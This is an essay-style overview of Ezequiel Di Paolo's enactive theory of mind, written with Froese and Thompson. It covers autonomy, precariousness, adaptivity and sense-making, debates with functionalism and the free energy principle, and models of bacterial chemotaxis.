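# Ezequiel Di Paolo's overviews of the enactive approach, written with Tom Froese and Evan Thompson

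## The three texts and the ideas they inherited

The enactive approach is a theory of mind in philosophy and cognitive science, according to which cognition is the activity of a self-maintaining living body for which the world has significance. On this view, a bacterium swimming towards sugar is doing the same general kind of thing as a person looking for lunch. Both have to maintain themselves and meet things that help or hinder them. The approach grew out of theoretical biology in the 1970s and got its name from a 1991 book. Researchers have since applied it in psychology, neuroscience, robotics and the study of social life.

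Three overview texts set out the definitions of the enactive approach, and Ezequiel Di Paolo wrote or co-wrote all of them. Mind & Life Europe, a research network, describes him as a research professor at the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque whose work combines cognitive science, phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience) and computational modelling. Tom Froese, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Breathing new life into cognitive science* that mind can be rooted in life only if social interaction partly constitutes our cognitive capacities. Evan Thompson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, co-wrote the 1991 book with two others.

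### The texts and their aims

Froese and Di Paolo published "The Enactive Approach: Theoretical Sketches From Cell to Society" in the journal *Pragmatics & Cognition* in 2011. Susana Ramírez's Spanish translation, *El enfoque enactivo. Bosquejos teóricos desde la célula hasta la sociedad*, appeared in 2024. They meant the paper to be both an advanced introduction for researchers and a contribution of their own. After condensing the theory, they use it to propose a new definition of social interaction, under which the participants must regulate the interaction together. Most of the material from cell to society is there to support that definition. Froese and Di Paolo think that explaining what happens between individuals first requires an account of what an individual is, and they look for it in biology. They acknowledge that the result is a set of sketches, with little about human language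 and an account of culture that needs more work.

The second text, *The Enactive Approach*, is a short chapter that Di Paolo and Thompson wrote for *The Routledge Handbook of Embodied Cognition* (2014), a guide for students and scholars. "Embodied cognition" is the umbrella term for theories on which the body is crucial for cognition. Di Paolo and Thompson complain that after decades of research nobody has settled what this claim means, and they divide it into three questions: what is meant by "body", what is meant by "cognition", and what is meant by "crucial"? They answer the last by holding that the link is constitutive, so that being a body, in their special sense of the word, is part of what it is to be a cognitive system. A merely causal link would be like the one between a power supply and a radio programme. Most of the chapter explains their special sense of "body".

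Di Paolo wrote the third text, "The Enactive Conception of Life", alone. It appeared in 2018 in *The Oxford Handbook of 4E Cognition*; the four Es are embodied, embedded, enactive and extended. The editors put it in the part headed "What is Cognition?", which suggests its purpose. If cognition is something living bodies do because they are alive, the theory needs a conception of life that can support that claim, and the chapter sets one out.

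All three texts are still in use. At least 201 later publications cite the 2011 article. The second edition of *The Routledge Handbook of Embodied Cognition* (Shapiro and Spaulding, 2024) again includes a chapter by Di Paolo and Thompson under the old title. A Portuguese translation of the 2018 chapter appeared in 2021, according to the list kept by Di Paolo's research group (IAS-Research, *Publications*). A subtler sign is that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy now states the core commitment of enactivism in terms of the "precarious" and "adaptive" activities of living creatures, two words that entered the theory largely through Di Paolo's work.

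### What the authors oppose

Froese and Di Paolo describe a small but growing community united by its rejection of computationalism, the view that thinking is computation. On this view, a mind encodes information about the world in internal representations, works on them according to rules, and produces behaviour as a result. Computationalism is often based on functionalism, which holds that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. Pain, for example, is whatever state typically results from damage and leads to avoidance. If functionalism is right, living tissue is one of many materials that could support a mind, and its being alive has no special importance.

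Di Paolo and Thompson criticize this picture over how one decides what counts as the system, a question its defenders seldom discuss. Scientists usually set the boundaries of a river, a galaxy or a community from outside, according to convenience, habit or the timescale that interests them. Cognitive scientists, they argue, do the same with robots, agents and bodies. Unlike a river, however, a living body keeps making and repairing the boundary between itself and its surroundings, whether or not anyone observes it. Di Paolo and Thompson call this self-individuation and hold that a theory of how bodies can be cognitive has to account for it. Froese and Di Paolo make a parallel complaint about traditional robotics, where the researcher decides to call a collection of parts an "agent".

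The obvious functionalist reply is that making and repairing a boundary is also something a system does, so it can be added to the functional description. The point about conventional boundaries doesn't rule this out. Di Paolo and his co-authors answer with a further idea, precariousness, which means that a process in a self-sustaining network would stop if the network's support were removed. Whether functional terms can capture precariousness is a separate argument, and the case against functionalism depends on it much more than on the remarks about rivers and robots.

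Di Paolo and Thompson also disagree with other embodied accounts of cognition. One view, which they associate with Alvin Goldman and Vittorio Gallese among others, is that the body matters because bodily action supplies the format in which the brain represents things. Somebody watching a hand grasp a cup might represent the grasp in the same motor code that would guide their own hand. Another view, which they associate with Andy Clark and Michael Wheeler, is that the body matters because it saves computation. A person who turns a jigsaw piece over in their fingers doesn't have to rotate it in imagination. Both ideas may well be true, but Di Paolo and Thompson object that they leave the old notion of cognition unchanged and give the body a supporting part in it, so an embodied science built on them would not be a real alternative to the tradition it set out to replace.

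### Self-production, from the cell to other systems

The alternative starts from the cell. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela asked what kind of organisation makes something alive. Their answer was self-production, which they called autopoiesis. Di Paolo and Thompson explain it with a two-step loop. A cell's membrane holds its contents together; without it, the catalysts inside would drift apart, and the reactions that depend on them would slow drastically or stop. Those reactions in turn produce the components that repair the membrane, so the membrane and the metabolism depend on each other. This pattern of mutual production persists while matter and energy pass through the cell.

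A real cell contains many such dependencies, but even the simple loop shows the idea's appeal. It produces an individual with an inside and an outside, separated by a boundary that the cell itself makes.

Varela then asked how much of this depended on chemistry. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), he generalised self-production into a broader notion, autonomy. He found a similar logic in the nervous system and in immune networks, where processes sustain one another without making a cell wall, and he hinted that conversations might show it too. He finished the book as scholar in residence at the Lindisfarne Association, an institute that Thompson's parents had founded. In an introduction to *The Embodied Mind*, Thompson recalls meeting Varela at a conference there in 1977.

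His definition, as Froese and Di Paolo quote it, has two clauses. The processes of an autonomous system depend on each other recursively, as a network, for their generation and realisation, and they constitute the system as a recognisable unity in the domain where they exist. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, citing Thompson's book *Mind in Life*, gives a version with a third clause, that the processes determine a domain of possible interactions with the environment. Froese and Di Paolo treat this as a consequence of the definition, since a system that marks itself off from its surroundings also fixes the ways it can interact with them and still persist. This small difference matters because, if the third clause follows from the other two, anything that produces itself already has a relation to a world, and that relation doesn't have to be established separately.

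Di Paolo and Thompson have since edited an annotated edition of Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (2025). It has an introductory essay for each part and more than 220 marginal notes.

### Enaction and its varieties

The enactive approach got its name from *The Embodied Mind*, which Varela and Thompson began in Paris in the summer of 1986 and published with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in 1991. *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* (Thompson, 2025) repeats the book's short definition of enaction: "A history of structural coupling that brings forth a world". Structural coupling is the long process in which a living thing and its surroundings shape one another. Varela, Thompson and Rosch meant the definition to counter the idea that a ready-made mind forms representations of a ready-made world. They drew on the phenomenologists Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and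 on the Buddhist Madhyamaka school, which holds that objects of cognition depend in part on the cognition itself.

Colour was one of their main examples. Animal species differ widely in the colours they can see, and these differences are not simply better or worse views of a single set of colours. Thompson takes this as evidence that an animal's ways of sensing and moving help constitute the colours in its world. The variety among species fits that reading, but it also fits the more cautious view that each species picks out different features of a world that exists independently of it, so the example illustrates the thesis without proving it.

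Others soon used the name for different theories. The best known is that of the philosopher Alva Noë, who holds that perceiving means using a practical grasp of how sensory stimulation changes as one moves. When the eye moves along a straight line, the stimulation stays the same, whereas along a curve it changes. On Noë's account, seeing something as straight consists in familiarity with patterns like this. In support, Thompson cites experiments by Mark Wexler in which people judged depth and shape differently when they produced a visual change by their own movement than when someone moved them passively through the same change. This is good evidence that self-produced movement matters to what one perceives, but it does not bear on whether the perceiver has to be a self-producing living thing. That question most occupies Di Paolo and his co-authors, who start with what makes a perceiver an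 individual at all, which Noë takes as given.

Noë also long resisted the talk of bringing forth a world, maintaining that what we make is experience. In 2021 he wrote that the gap between the two views was smaller than he had thought, since acting in a situation alters it. Thompson has argued in reply that Noë's own analyses support the stronger claim that we bring forth a world. Froese and Di Paolo had left open whether any essential difference remains, but they said that most published criticism of "enactivism" is aimed at Noë's version in particular, so it cannot simply be applied to theirs.

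Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend radical enactivism. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that basic minds have no content, meaning that simple perceiving and acting involve nothing that represents the world, truly or falsely, as being a certain way. Di Paolo and Thompson also deny that basic cognition consists in representing states of affairs, but Hutto and Myin suspect that describing organisms as "making sense" of things implicitly reintroduces representation. They also think the enactive approach counts too many things as cognition. They call it "autopoietic enactivism", a label Hutto had already used in *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life* (2011), a commentary on Thompson.

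Di Paolo and Thompson call the label "descriptive but potentially misleading". It correctly identifies the approach's origins, but they write that the main theoretical work since then has extended the original autopoietic framework and perhaps even departed from it. They agree that self-production alone cannot explain every feature of mind, so a critic who shows this has not refuted them.

### The gap in self-production

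Their agreement is easiest to see in the example of the bacterium. Self-production is all or nothing, because at any moment a cell's processes either are regenerating the network or are not. A bacterium can survive in both a weak sugar solution and a richer one, and Maturana and Varela's definition does not distinguish between the two situations. Yet the bacterium detects changes in concentration as it swims and alters course accordingly. Thompson writes in *Living Ways of Sense-Making* (2011) that sucrose is food for the bacterium and that more of it is better than less. The definition does not explain what makes more sucrose better.

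One could say that whatever destroys the cell is bad for it. This yields a norm, a standard by which things can go well or badly, but it doesn't distinguish between two events that the cell will survive. A biologist could rank those events by how close each brings the cell to dying, but nothing in the definition makes that ranking matter to the cell. In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela tried to use autopoiesis to explain how organisms can have purposes of their own. Di Paolo argued in 2005 that the explanation also needs adaptivity, an autonomous system's capacity to register whether its condition is improving or worsening and to regulate itself accordingly. Thompson accepted this, writing that minimal self-production is not sufficient for purposes and norms.

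In *Living systems*, Villalobos and Ward compare Maturana's later theory with the enactive approach on whether living things call for a vocabulary of purpose and value that scientists avoid elsewhere in nature. Maturana thought that they do not. For him, calling some conditions "better" for a bacterium is part of the observer's description, and a theory of living systems has nothing to add to it. Di Paolo, Froese and Thompson think that those conditions are better for the bacterium itself.

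## Autonomy: how a living body sets itself apart

If some conditions are better for the bacterium itself, the bacterium has to be more than a region biologists mark off for convenience. Di Paolo and Thompson try to show that certain systems, which they call autonomous, mark themselves off. They define autonomy as operational closure together with precariousness. The exact meanings of these two terms are easiest to learn from their procedure for testing whether a system is autonomous.

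### The test, worked on a simple cell

A scientist chooses some processes to observe, disturbs them one at a time, and records what happens to the others. Sometimes another process changes but continues, as when someone turns a thermostat's dial and the room settles at a new temperature. Di Paolo and Thompson call this a contextual effect. If the other process stops, as temperature regulation does when someone unplugs the air conditioning, then the disturbed process was an enabling condition for it in those circumstances.

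For every enabling condition she finds, the scientist draws an arrow from the process she disturbed to the process that stopped. She then looks for an operationally closed set of processes, meaning one in which each member has at least one arrow coming from another member and at least one going to another.

Di Paolo and Thompson apply the test to the loop between a cell's membrane and its metabolism. We can add two processes that fail the test: the supply of sugar in the surrounding water and the build-up of waste outside the cell.

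| Process | Arrow from another of the four | Arrow to another of the four | In the closed network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar supply | none | to metabolism | no |
| Metabolism | from sugar supply and membrane | to membrane and waste | yes |
| Membrane | from metabolism | to metabolism | yes |
| Waste build-up | from metabolism | none | no |

Metabolism and the membrane sustain each other, so these two form the closed network. The sugar supply is outside it because metabolism needs sugar, but nothing the cell does maintains the supply. Di Paolo and Thompson make the same point about sunlight, which plants need for photosynthesis although the sun would shine without them. The waste is also outside the network because metabolism produces it, but the cell would carry on if it were rinsed away.

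Without the sugar, the membrane would also eventually break down, so one could draw an arrow from the sugar to the membrane too. Such indirect arrows don't change the result, because there is still no arrow to the sugar supply or from the waste. The network depends on the sugar and affects the water around it, so "closed" does not mean sealed off.

### What the observer decides

Di Paolo and Thompson accept that the scientist's interests, tools and training determine which processes she studies. If she never studies the membrane and the metabolism together, she will miss the loop. But once she has found a closed network, they argue, its closure is a fact about the processes. Further research may show that the network is larger than she thought, but the smaller network remains closed unless some of its processes stop.

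This seems right for the membrane and the metabolism, but how the scientist describes a process also affects what belongs to the network. Suppose she had listed "getting rid of waste" instead of "waste build-up outside the cell". Blocking that process might poison the metabolism, and if it did, the process would have an outgoing arrow and join the network. If she had instead treated the cell's whole upkeep as one process, it would have no second process to form a loop with. Di Paolo and Thompson say closure is not arbitrary "if we observe it at the right level", but they don't give a separate rule for finding that level.

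The wording of the test also has a gap. A plant cell, the sugar it releases, and an animal cell that lives on the sugar together count as closed, because every process in the set has an arrow from another member and an arrow to another member, even though the plant cell doesn't need the animal cell. Requiring that the arrows lead from any process in the set to any other would fix this, since the plant cell and the animal cell would then count as two networks. The test needs this small repair if closure is supposed to determine where one individual ends.

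Mathematicians have also started to work on the definition. *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) restates the 2014 chapter's version of closure in category theory, a branch of mathematics that characterises things by the arrows between them.

Even with the repair, the test doesn't have to yield exactly one individual per organism. Di Paolo and Thompson describe the human body as several overlapping autonomous systems, including the nervous system and the immune system. They add that such systems can include non-organic parts, such as a neural prosthesis.

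### Why closure needs precariousness

Varela treated closure as enough for autonomy in his formal definition of 1979. Di Paolo and Thompson think this condition is too easy to meet. Their counterexample is a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which a fixed rule sets each square's next state from the states of its neighbours. Once the grid has settled into equilibrium, each square stays as it is because its neighbours stay as they are. The squares depend on one another in a circle, so they form a closed network, but a trivial one.

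Di Paolo and his co-authors therefore add the condition of precariousness. A process in a closed network is precarious if it would stop or run down without the network's support. Everything material runs down eventually, so the condition concerns what happens when that support is removed.

Di Paolo and Thompson argue that precariousness is a separate requirement because a process that depends on another member of the network may not stop when the other members do. It may have several sources of support, some of which the scientist has not found. For example, a cell might be lodged in a pore in a rock, so narrow that the rock would hold the catalysts together if the membrane burst. To test whether the metabolism is precarious, one removes everything the network contributes and sees whether outside support alone keeps it going. In the pore it might, and then the metabolism is not precarious.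 In open water the catalysts drift apart and the metabolism stops, so it is precarious. The metabolism needs sugar in both places, but this outside dependence does not count against its being precarious, because sugar alone could not sustain it.

The same cell can therefore be autonomous in open water but not in the pore. The definition allows this because it refers to the circumstances that removing the network would create, but this is a little odd for a property that is supposed to belong to the cell itself.

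Di Paolo and Thompson use the definition to describe life as a set of processes that each tend to stop unless the others keep them going. They note that many bodily processes would kill the organism if they ran unchecked. An autonomous system is therefore restless, because it needs matter and energy from outside and has to keep counteracting the tendencies of its own parts to stop or run unchecked.

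Precariousness excludes trivial cases like the settled grid, whose squares would go on existing whatever happened to the pattern. A candle flame is harder to exclude, because it appears to be both closed and precarious. Its heat vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour supplies the heat. If either process stops, so does the other, and usually nothing outside takes over.

*Pregnant Agencies*, a paper on the interactions between mother and fetus, contains one response. On this account, all systems far from equilibrium tend to decay, but organisms are special because they must act to manage a tension between producing themselves and keeping themselves distinct. That goes beyond the 2014 definition. Di Paolo and Thompson could also accept that the flame is autonomous but deny that it is cognitive, because they hold that cognition requires adaptivity as well. But then autonomy alone would distinguish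 living bodies from other things less clearly than their discussion of rivers and galaxies suggests.

### The argument against functionalism

Precariousness also carries the main argument against functionalism. As Di Paolo and Thompson present it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A functional description specifies a system by the positive contributions its parts make.
2. Precariousness is not a contribution. It is the lack of any property permanent enough to keep a process going without the network.
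3. A functional description can imitate the effects of this lack, for instance with an equation that makes some quantity decay. But in a really autonomous system, whatever carried out the imitation would be precarious too, and the description leaves that out.
4. So functional descriptions can approximate autonomy but never fully capture it.

The second step may be true, but it doesn't help much. Functional descriptions often cover what would happen if something were missing. "This process would stop without the network" is a statement of that kind, and it is also Di Paolo and Thompson's definition of precariousness. They count it as a strength that their test is operational, meaning that one can apply it by intervening and watching. A functionalist can use the same test, and it doesn't refer to what the processes are made of.

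The third step is stronger. A cell decays unless something prevents it, whereas a simulated cell decays because a stored rule makes it decay, and that rule remains intact when the simulated cell dies. Simulated decay therefore really does differ from actual decay. But a functionalist can accept this and ask for a system, made of any material, whose parts actually run down without each other. The argument then restricts which systems qualify but doesn't show that the material matters in itself.

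Di Paolo and Thompson also call precariousness an unavoidable aspect of materiality. Perhaps they mean that matter can fail in more ways than any description could list. That is plausible, but it is equally true of a laptop, so it cannot distinguish organisms from machines.

### Computers, robots and a machine that feeds itself

The overviews discuss actual machines only briefly. Froese and Di Paolo write that a computer has a static identity, which people impose on a physical substrate from outside. This identity doesn't depend on any activity to persist, and the computer generally remains what it was if someone removes a component. They object to calling robots "agents" for the same reason.

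Di Paolo and Thompson add that a model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous, just as a fluid dynamics model of a river is not a river. They also don't think conventional computation can fully model autonomy, even with equations that describe continuous change. A full model may need a material system whose processes really are closed and precarious, and they write that a computer "does not typically work in this way".

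The word "typically" allows for exceptions among computers, and Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, tried to describe one. They start with a thermostat whose sensor is in one house and whose heater is in another, so the sensor affects the heater but the heater doesn't affect the sensor. Putting both in the same house closes the circuit, because the heater then warms the air that the sensor measures. They argue that a Turing machine, a simple computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape, is closed in the same way, since what the head writes now affects what it will read later.

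*Conscious enactive computation* (2018) objects that a feedback loop of this sort is not enough, because it only concerns how a system behaves, whereas the autonomy of living things concerns how a system constitutes itself. It refers to Froese and Tom Ziemke's distinction between the "behavioral autonomy" of, say, a dishwasher on a timer and the "constitutive autonomy" of organisms.

Villalobos and Dewhurst partly answer this objection when they discuss precariousness. In an ordinary computer, the power stays on whether the calculations are right or wrong. They imagine instead a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical energy and calculates where to find more. The energy supply enables the calculations and the calculations enable the energy supply, so the two processes are closed by Di Paolo and Thompson's test. They also seem precarious, at least if nobody recharges the machine.

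But the wheels and circuits lie outside this loop. When the energy runs out, they stay where they are, and someone could restart the machine a year later, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. Villalobos and Dewhurst claim only that their machine would have some degree of precariousness "or something close to that", and they leave individuation and purpose aside.

The functionalist's best reply is to extend the example so that the machine also builds and repairs its own circuits, out of parts that would otherwise disintegrate. Nothing in the 2014 definition would exclude this machine, because Di Paolo and Thompson explicitly allow bodies that don't consist only of biochemical processes. They would have to call it autonomous, and the functionalist could say that the pattern of dependencies was what mattered all along.

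I think this reply succeeds against the claim that functional terms cannot capture autonomy.

It does not show that an ordinary computer running the right program would have a mind, though many functionalists believe one could. On that question, the two sides disagree about whether a mind has to maintain itself at all, and the argument from precariousness doesn't settle this.

### Precariousness in the Game of Life

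Di Paolo later returned to the concept with Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, in *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023). They distinguish three types of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They characterise each type by which aspects of a system are built into its definition and which emerge and would therefore disintegrate without ongoing maintenance.

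Their toy model is a glider in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton played out on a grid of squares. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that re-forms every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Unlike the grid and the rule, the glider is not hardwired, and a collision can destroy it.

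A follow-up by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, describes the glider as a network of 352 processes with 5,912 dependency links. Thirty-two of the processes have arrows coming in but none going out. Beer and his co-authors treat these as waste and place them outside the closed network, for the same reason as the waste in the four-process cell. They also state that systemic precariousness requires the individual to emerge from an underlying substrate into which it can decay.

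They then counted every arrangement of a glider and its nearby squares. Only about one in 786 lets the glider survive the next step. The count weights all surroundings equally, and most of them are crowded. In an empty grid, a glider goes on indefinitely. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* recommends the same kind of toy model for studying limits on survival that arise from within a system.

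This work weakens the strong form of Di Paolo and Thompson's 2014 claim that precariousness escapes functional description. They used a cellular automaton to show how trivial closure can be, but the cellular automaton here contains an individual that can fall apart, and one can state exactly what that involves. The work leaves room for a weaker claim, that a model can make some things precarious only by holding others fixed. Gliders can decay, but the grid and the rule never do, whereas in a cell the molecules that do the maintaining also need maintenance.

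Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone as soon as anything disrupts its organisation. They point out that one could instead count it as surviving if it re-formed immediately, which would move the boundary between life and death. So even when every dependency in a system is known, an observer has to decide how much disruption an individual can survive.

### The dispute over the free energy principle

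The free energy principle is a more ambitious mathematical account of living things. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it first for the brain and later for organisms in general. According to the principle, anything that persists must avoid states that are improbable for it, such as a body temperature of 45°C in a human being. A state's "surprisal" measures its improbability as the negative logarithm of its probability. Organisms cannot calculate surprisal directly, but one can describe them as minimising free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprisal.

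To say where the organism ends, the theory uses a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that separates internal from external variables statistically:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning the state of the outside gives us no more information about the inside. Several researchers have suggested that this is the enactive idea of closure in mathematical form, and that the two theories could merge.

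Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, argue that they can't, at least as the principle stood at the time. One of their objections is that a Markov blanket is not self-distinction, the activity by which an organism keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. The organism produces its membrane, whereas the modeller assumes the blanket. The membrane is also only part of how organisms keep themselves distinct. Bacteria, for example, have an internal defence that acts against viruses after they have entered the cell. And many influences, such as radiation and heat, reach the inside of an organism directly, without passing through anything like a sensory state. They regard this as a challenge rather than an outright contradiction, since much depends on how one defines "internal" and "external".

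They press their other objection harder. The standard version of the principle assumes that a system approaches a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any given condition no longer changes over time. Organisms, they argue, have histories. Learning to drive, for example, does more than move someone from one existing state to another, because it changes what the person can do and which differences in the world matter to them. A fixed set of probabilities cannot represent this. Even if organisms passed between many temporary steady states, the theory would not explain the transitions, which are what enactivists most want to understand. Here they do claim an incompatibility, though they do not claim to prove that no future version could overcome it.

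In *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, Bogotá replies that the objection misreads the principle. A second formulation concerns the paths a system takes through its possible states and does not need the steady-state assumption. He proposes using the principle to model how organisms maintain themselves, without treating it as a definition of life or mind.

This answers the objection about steady states well, but only partly answers the one about history. A path runs through a space of possible states, and the modeller has to specify that space. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer had argued that living things change the space itself, because new skills and bodily structures add variables to it. Dropping the steady state does not by itself explain how that happens. The path-based version still needs a way to separate the organism from its environment, so the objection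 about Markov blankets remains. If the principle is only a modelling tool, however, there is less disagreement, because Di Paolo and colleagues accept that it can be useful for particular problems.

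## Adaptivity, sense-making and agency: how things come to matter to an organism

A starving cell can still satisfy the definition of autonomy, because its processes keep sustaining one another until they stop. The definition does not cover what the cell does in the meantime. Di Paolo proposed adaptivity in 2005 to fill this gap. Froese and Di Paolo restate the proposal in their 2011 article and use it to define sense-making and agency.

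### Survivable states and the direction of change

Any self-producing system, such as a cell, can withstand some disturbance. Froese and Di Paolo call the range of events it can survive its viability set. They assume that this set is finite and has a boundary. The boundary may move over time because what a cell can survive depends on its organisation and present state. As the cell's condition changes, the cell follows a trajectory through the set.

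Suppose, to simplify, that only a cell's energy reserve matters and that the cell dies if the reserve falls below 10 units. Two cells each have 40 units. One is losing 5 units an hour and will reach the limit in six hours, while the other is gaining. Both are autonomous. An adaptive cell can register how current changes are shaping its trajectory and regulate the conditions of that trajectory, for instance by slowing the loss.

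A cell that lacks these capacities may still be robust. For example, a thick wall might let it survive a drought without responding to it. A cell that takes up salts to retain water as it dries out is adaptive, because it compensates for a harmful tendency before that tendency kills it. Froese and Di Paolo also distinguish adaptivity from evolutionary adaptation. A trait can be an adaptation because it helped the organism's ancestors reproduce, whereas adaptivity occurs within a living organism as it compensates.

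The cell has no outside view of the boundary, but Froese and Di Paolo say it can still tell that it is getting closer. It can gauge the kind and severity of a tendency by the change in the regulatory resources it has to use. If the cell has to work harder and harder to keep its water, the extra work is a measure of the trouble. This implies, though they don't discuss it, that what harms an organism can differ from what it treats as harmful. The cell would not register a slow poison as bad if the poison demanded no extra work until it was too late.

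Cummins (2020), in *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account*, explains why a theory of organisms needs something like adaptivity. Without it, the theory has no good account of stress, illness or fatigue, because it gives the cell no way to notice or respond to changes that don't kill it.

### From regulation to sense-making

Self-production alone supplies only the crude norm of not being destroyed. Froese and Di Paolo add that even destruction has no significance for the system, since the system no longer exists for it to be bad for. Varela tried in 1997 to find the source of significance in small and large breakdowns of self-production, but self-production does not come in degrees, and it is adaptivity that supplies them. Froese and Di Paolo suspect that Weber and Varela had assumed some form of adaptivity all along, and they make it an explicit requirement for sense-making.

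Di Paolo and Thompson derive sense-making from adaptive autonomy. An adaptive autonomous system produces its own identity in precarious conditions and registers those conditions as better or worse. This gives it a perspective from which some interactions count as helpful and others as harmful. Sense-making is conduct in relation to the norms that arise in this way. For example, a bacterium swims towards glucose, which feeds it, and away from phenol, which poisons it, but these molecules are food or poison only in relation to an organism.

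On this account, significance lies in the relation between an organism and its surroundings rather than in either one alone. The relation is asymmetrical because it exists only as long as the organism keeps itself going. Froese and Di Paolo use this point to criticise much of the work in robotics. A robot's sensors and motors relate it to its surroundings whatever the robot does, so a model of that relation captures how the behaviour functions but not what anything means to the agent.

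Froese and Di Paolo conclude that adaptive autonomy is the most basic form of life and sense-making the most basic process of living. Di Paolo and Thompson state the norm slightly more broadly, as the system's "continued existence and flourishing". It is not obvious where flourishing comes from, because we can only use the viability set to judge how close a cell is to dying. Either flourishing means staying far from the set's boundary, or it needs a separate standard.

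### What makes an organism an agent

Some adaptive regulation never leaves the body. A bacterium can respond to a shortage by reorganising its chemistry, or it can swim somewhere better. Froese and Di Paolo reserve the word "agency" for cases like swimming, in which the organism regulates its interaction with the environment. They take over three conditions that Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out in 2009:

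- Individuality: the system defines its own identity.
- Asymmetry: the system is a source of activity in relation to its environment.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity in relation to norms.

An agent is an autonomous system that adaptively regulates its interaction with its environment, and this regulation is necessary to preserve the system in precarious conditions.

Froese and Di Paolo illustrate the distinctions with everyday cases. Your hair moving in the wind is only a physical change. Your body regulating its internal temperature counts as living but not yet as action, while walking home counts as action. They consider both temperature regulation and the walk to be sense-making.

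Both kinds of regulation require two partly decoupled sets of processes within the organism. One continually builds the organism, and the other regulates the conditions under which this happens. In agency, the second set works through the organism's interaction with its environment. The organism's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves.

The phrase "necessary contribution" is a problem because a bacterium in a rich broth may not need to swim. Read strictly, the definition would make the bacterium an agent in a nutrient-poor solution but not in the broth, although it has the same abilities in both. The definition works better if the contribution only has to be necessary over the range of conditions in which the organism normally lives, but the 2011 article doesn't state it that way.

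Adaptivity and agency are also harder to distinguish in some of the other formulations. Bogotá (2024), in *Life, sense-making, and subjectivity*, quotes Di Paolo's 2018 chapter, which defines adaptivity as a system's capacity "to regulate its states and its relation to the environment". Regulating one's relation to the environment is most of what agency means in the 2011 article. Bogotá infers that living systems must be agents because they are adaptive. On the 2011 article's account, however, an organism that adjusted only its internal chemistry could be alive without being an agent.

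Few organisms could survive for long that way, because of the tension that *Pregnant Agencies* describes between producing oneself and keeping oneself distinct. A cell has to take in matter and energy to produce itself, but it also has to keep most of its surroundings out to remain distinct. It would dissolve if it let everything in and starve if it let nothing in. This tension never goes away, so the cell has to manage it through adaptive regulation, letting in some things, keeping out others, and changing the balance as its situation changes.

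### Bacteria that swim according to their metabolism

Biologists call movement towards or away from a chemical chemotaxis. A bacterium tumbles about until it happens to face a direction in which its exposure to sugar is rising, and then it swims forward. Di Paolo and Thompson report that for decades researchers studied this behaviour as if it had nothing to do with metabolism, so that a hungry bacterium and a full one would follow the same gradient. They cite evidence that this assumption often fails:

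- In some species, a chemical that excites the sensors exactly as an attractant does, but that the cell cannot metabolise, fails to attract it.
- Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops movement towards that attractant and no other.
- The presence of another chemical that the cell can metabolise stops movement towards all the attractants studied.

All three results make sense if the cell steers by the state of its own metabolism. A chemical the cell can't use leaves its metabolism unchanged, and so does one that experimenters have stopped it from breaking down. When the cell already has plenty of other food, a little more may make no difference. The first result would be very puzzling if the sensors alone steered the cell.

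In 2010, Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo built a computer model of this idea. They represented metabolism as a cycle of autocatalytic reactions, meaning reactions whose products speed up their own production. The cycle was far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so it captured part of what precariousness involves, and its state affected how the simulated bacterium moved. A cell could climb a sugar gradient this way, without a dedicated sugar sensor, if it tumbled less often when its metabolism sped up. Heading towards sugar would speed up its metabolism and keep it on course, while heading elsewhere would slow its metabolism and make it tumble into a new direction.

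The model reproduced a good range of observed behaviour. Simulated bacteria swam towards resources and away from chemicals that inhibited their metabolism. They stopped seeking resources when these were abundant, and stopped seeking a particular resource when the modellers inhibited its metabolism. They responded to the combined influence of several chemicals, and their behaviour depended on their past metabolism and actions.

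The simulation shows that a link between metabolism and movement is enough to produce all these behaviours, which makes the link a good candidate for explaining them in real bacteria. It doesn't show that sugar matters to anything, because Di Paolo and Thompson hold that a model of an autonomous system is not autonomous, so the simulated bacterium does no sense-making. The simulation bears on the narrower claim that an organism's behaviour can depend on its own condition rather than on the chemicals around it.

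That narrower claim creates a problem for the theory's usual example. Chemotaxis *often* depends on metabolism, but in some cases it may not. A bacterium whose chemotaxis did not depend on metabolism would swim towards sugar whether or not it needed any. It would register the sugar but not its own trajectory, so on the 2011 definition its swimming would not be adaptive regulation, even if many of its other processes were. Froese and Di Paolo can't reply that evolution has tuned its sensors to what is usually good for it, because they explicitly distinguish adaptivity from evolved usefulness.

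Cummins criticises the example for a related reason. Enactive authors usually draw a lone cell with a glucose sensor connected to its means of propulsion. As drawn, he writes, this is a simple control device, "not terribly different from a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile". The user chooses the thermostat's temperature, the programmer chooses the missile's target, and the enactive authors supply the goal in the drawing. Egbert and his colleagues' model is better in this respect because movement depends on the state of the process that the cell needs to exist, although the modellers still decided to connect movement to that process.

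Cummins thinks Di Paolo is probably right that a living being has to regulate itself, and that this doesn't follow from a purely causal description of the cell. But he disputes that adaptivity makes purpose a plain fact of nature. He compares the cell to the heart, which one can describe as muscle cells contracting in a regular rhythm without mentioning a function. The heart becomes a pump when we consider its place in the body, whose survival we all care about. Similarly, he argues, a community of observers agrees to see the cell as regulating itself.

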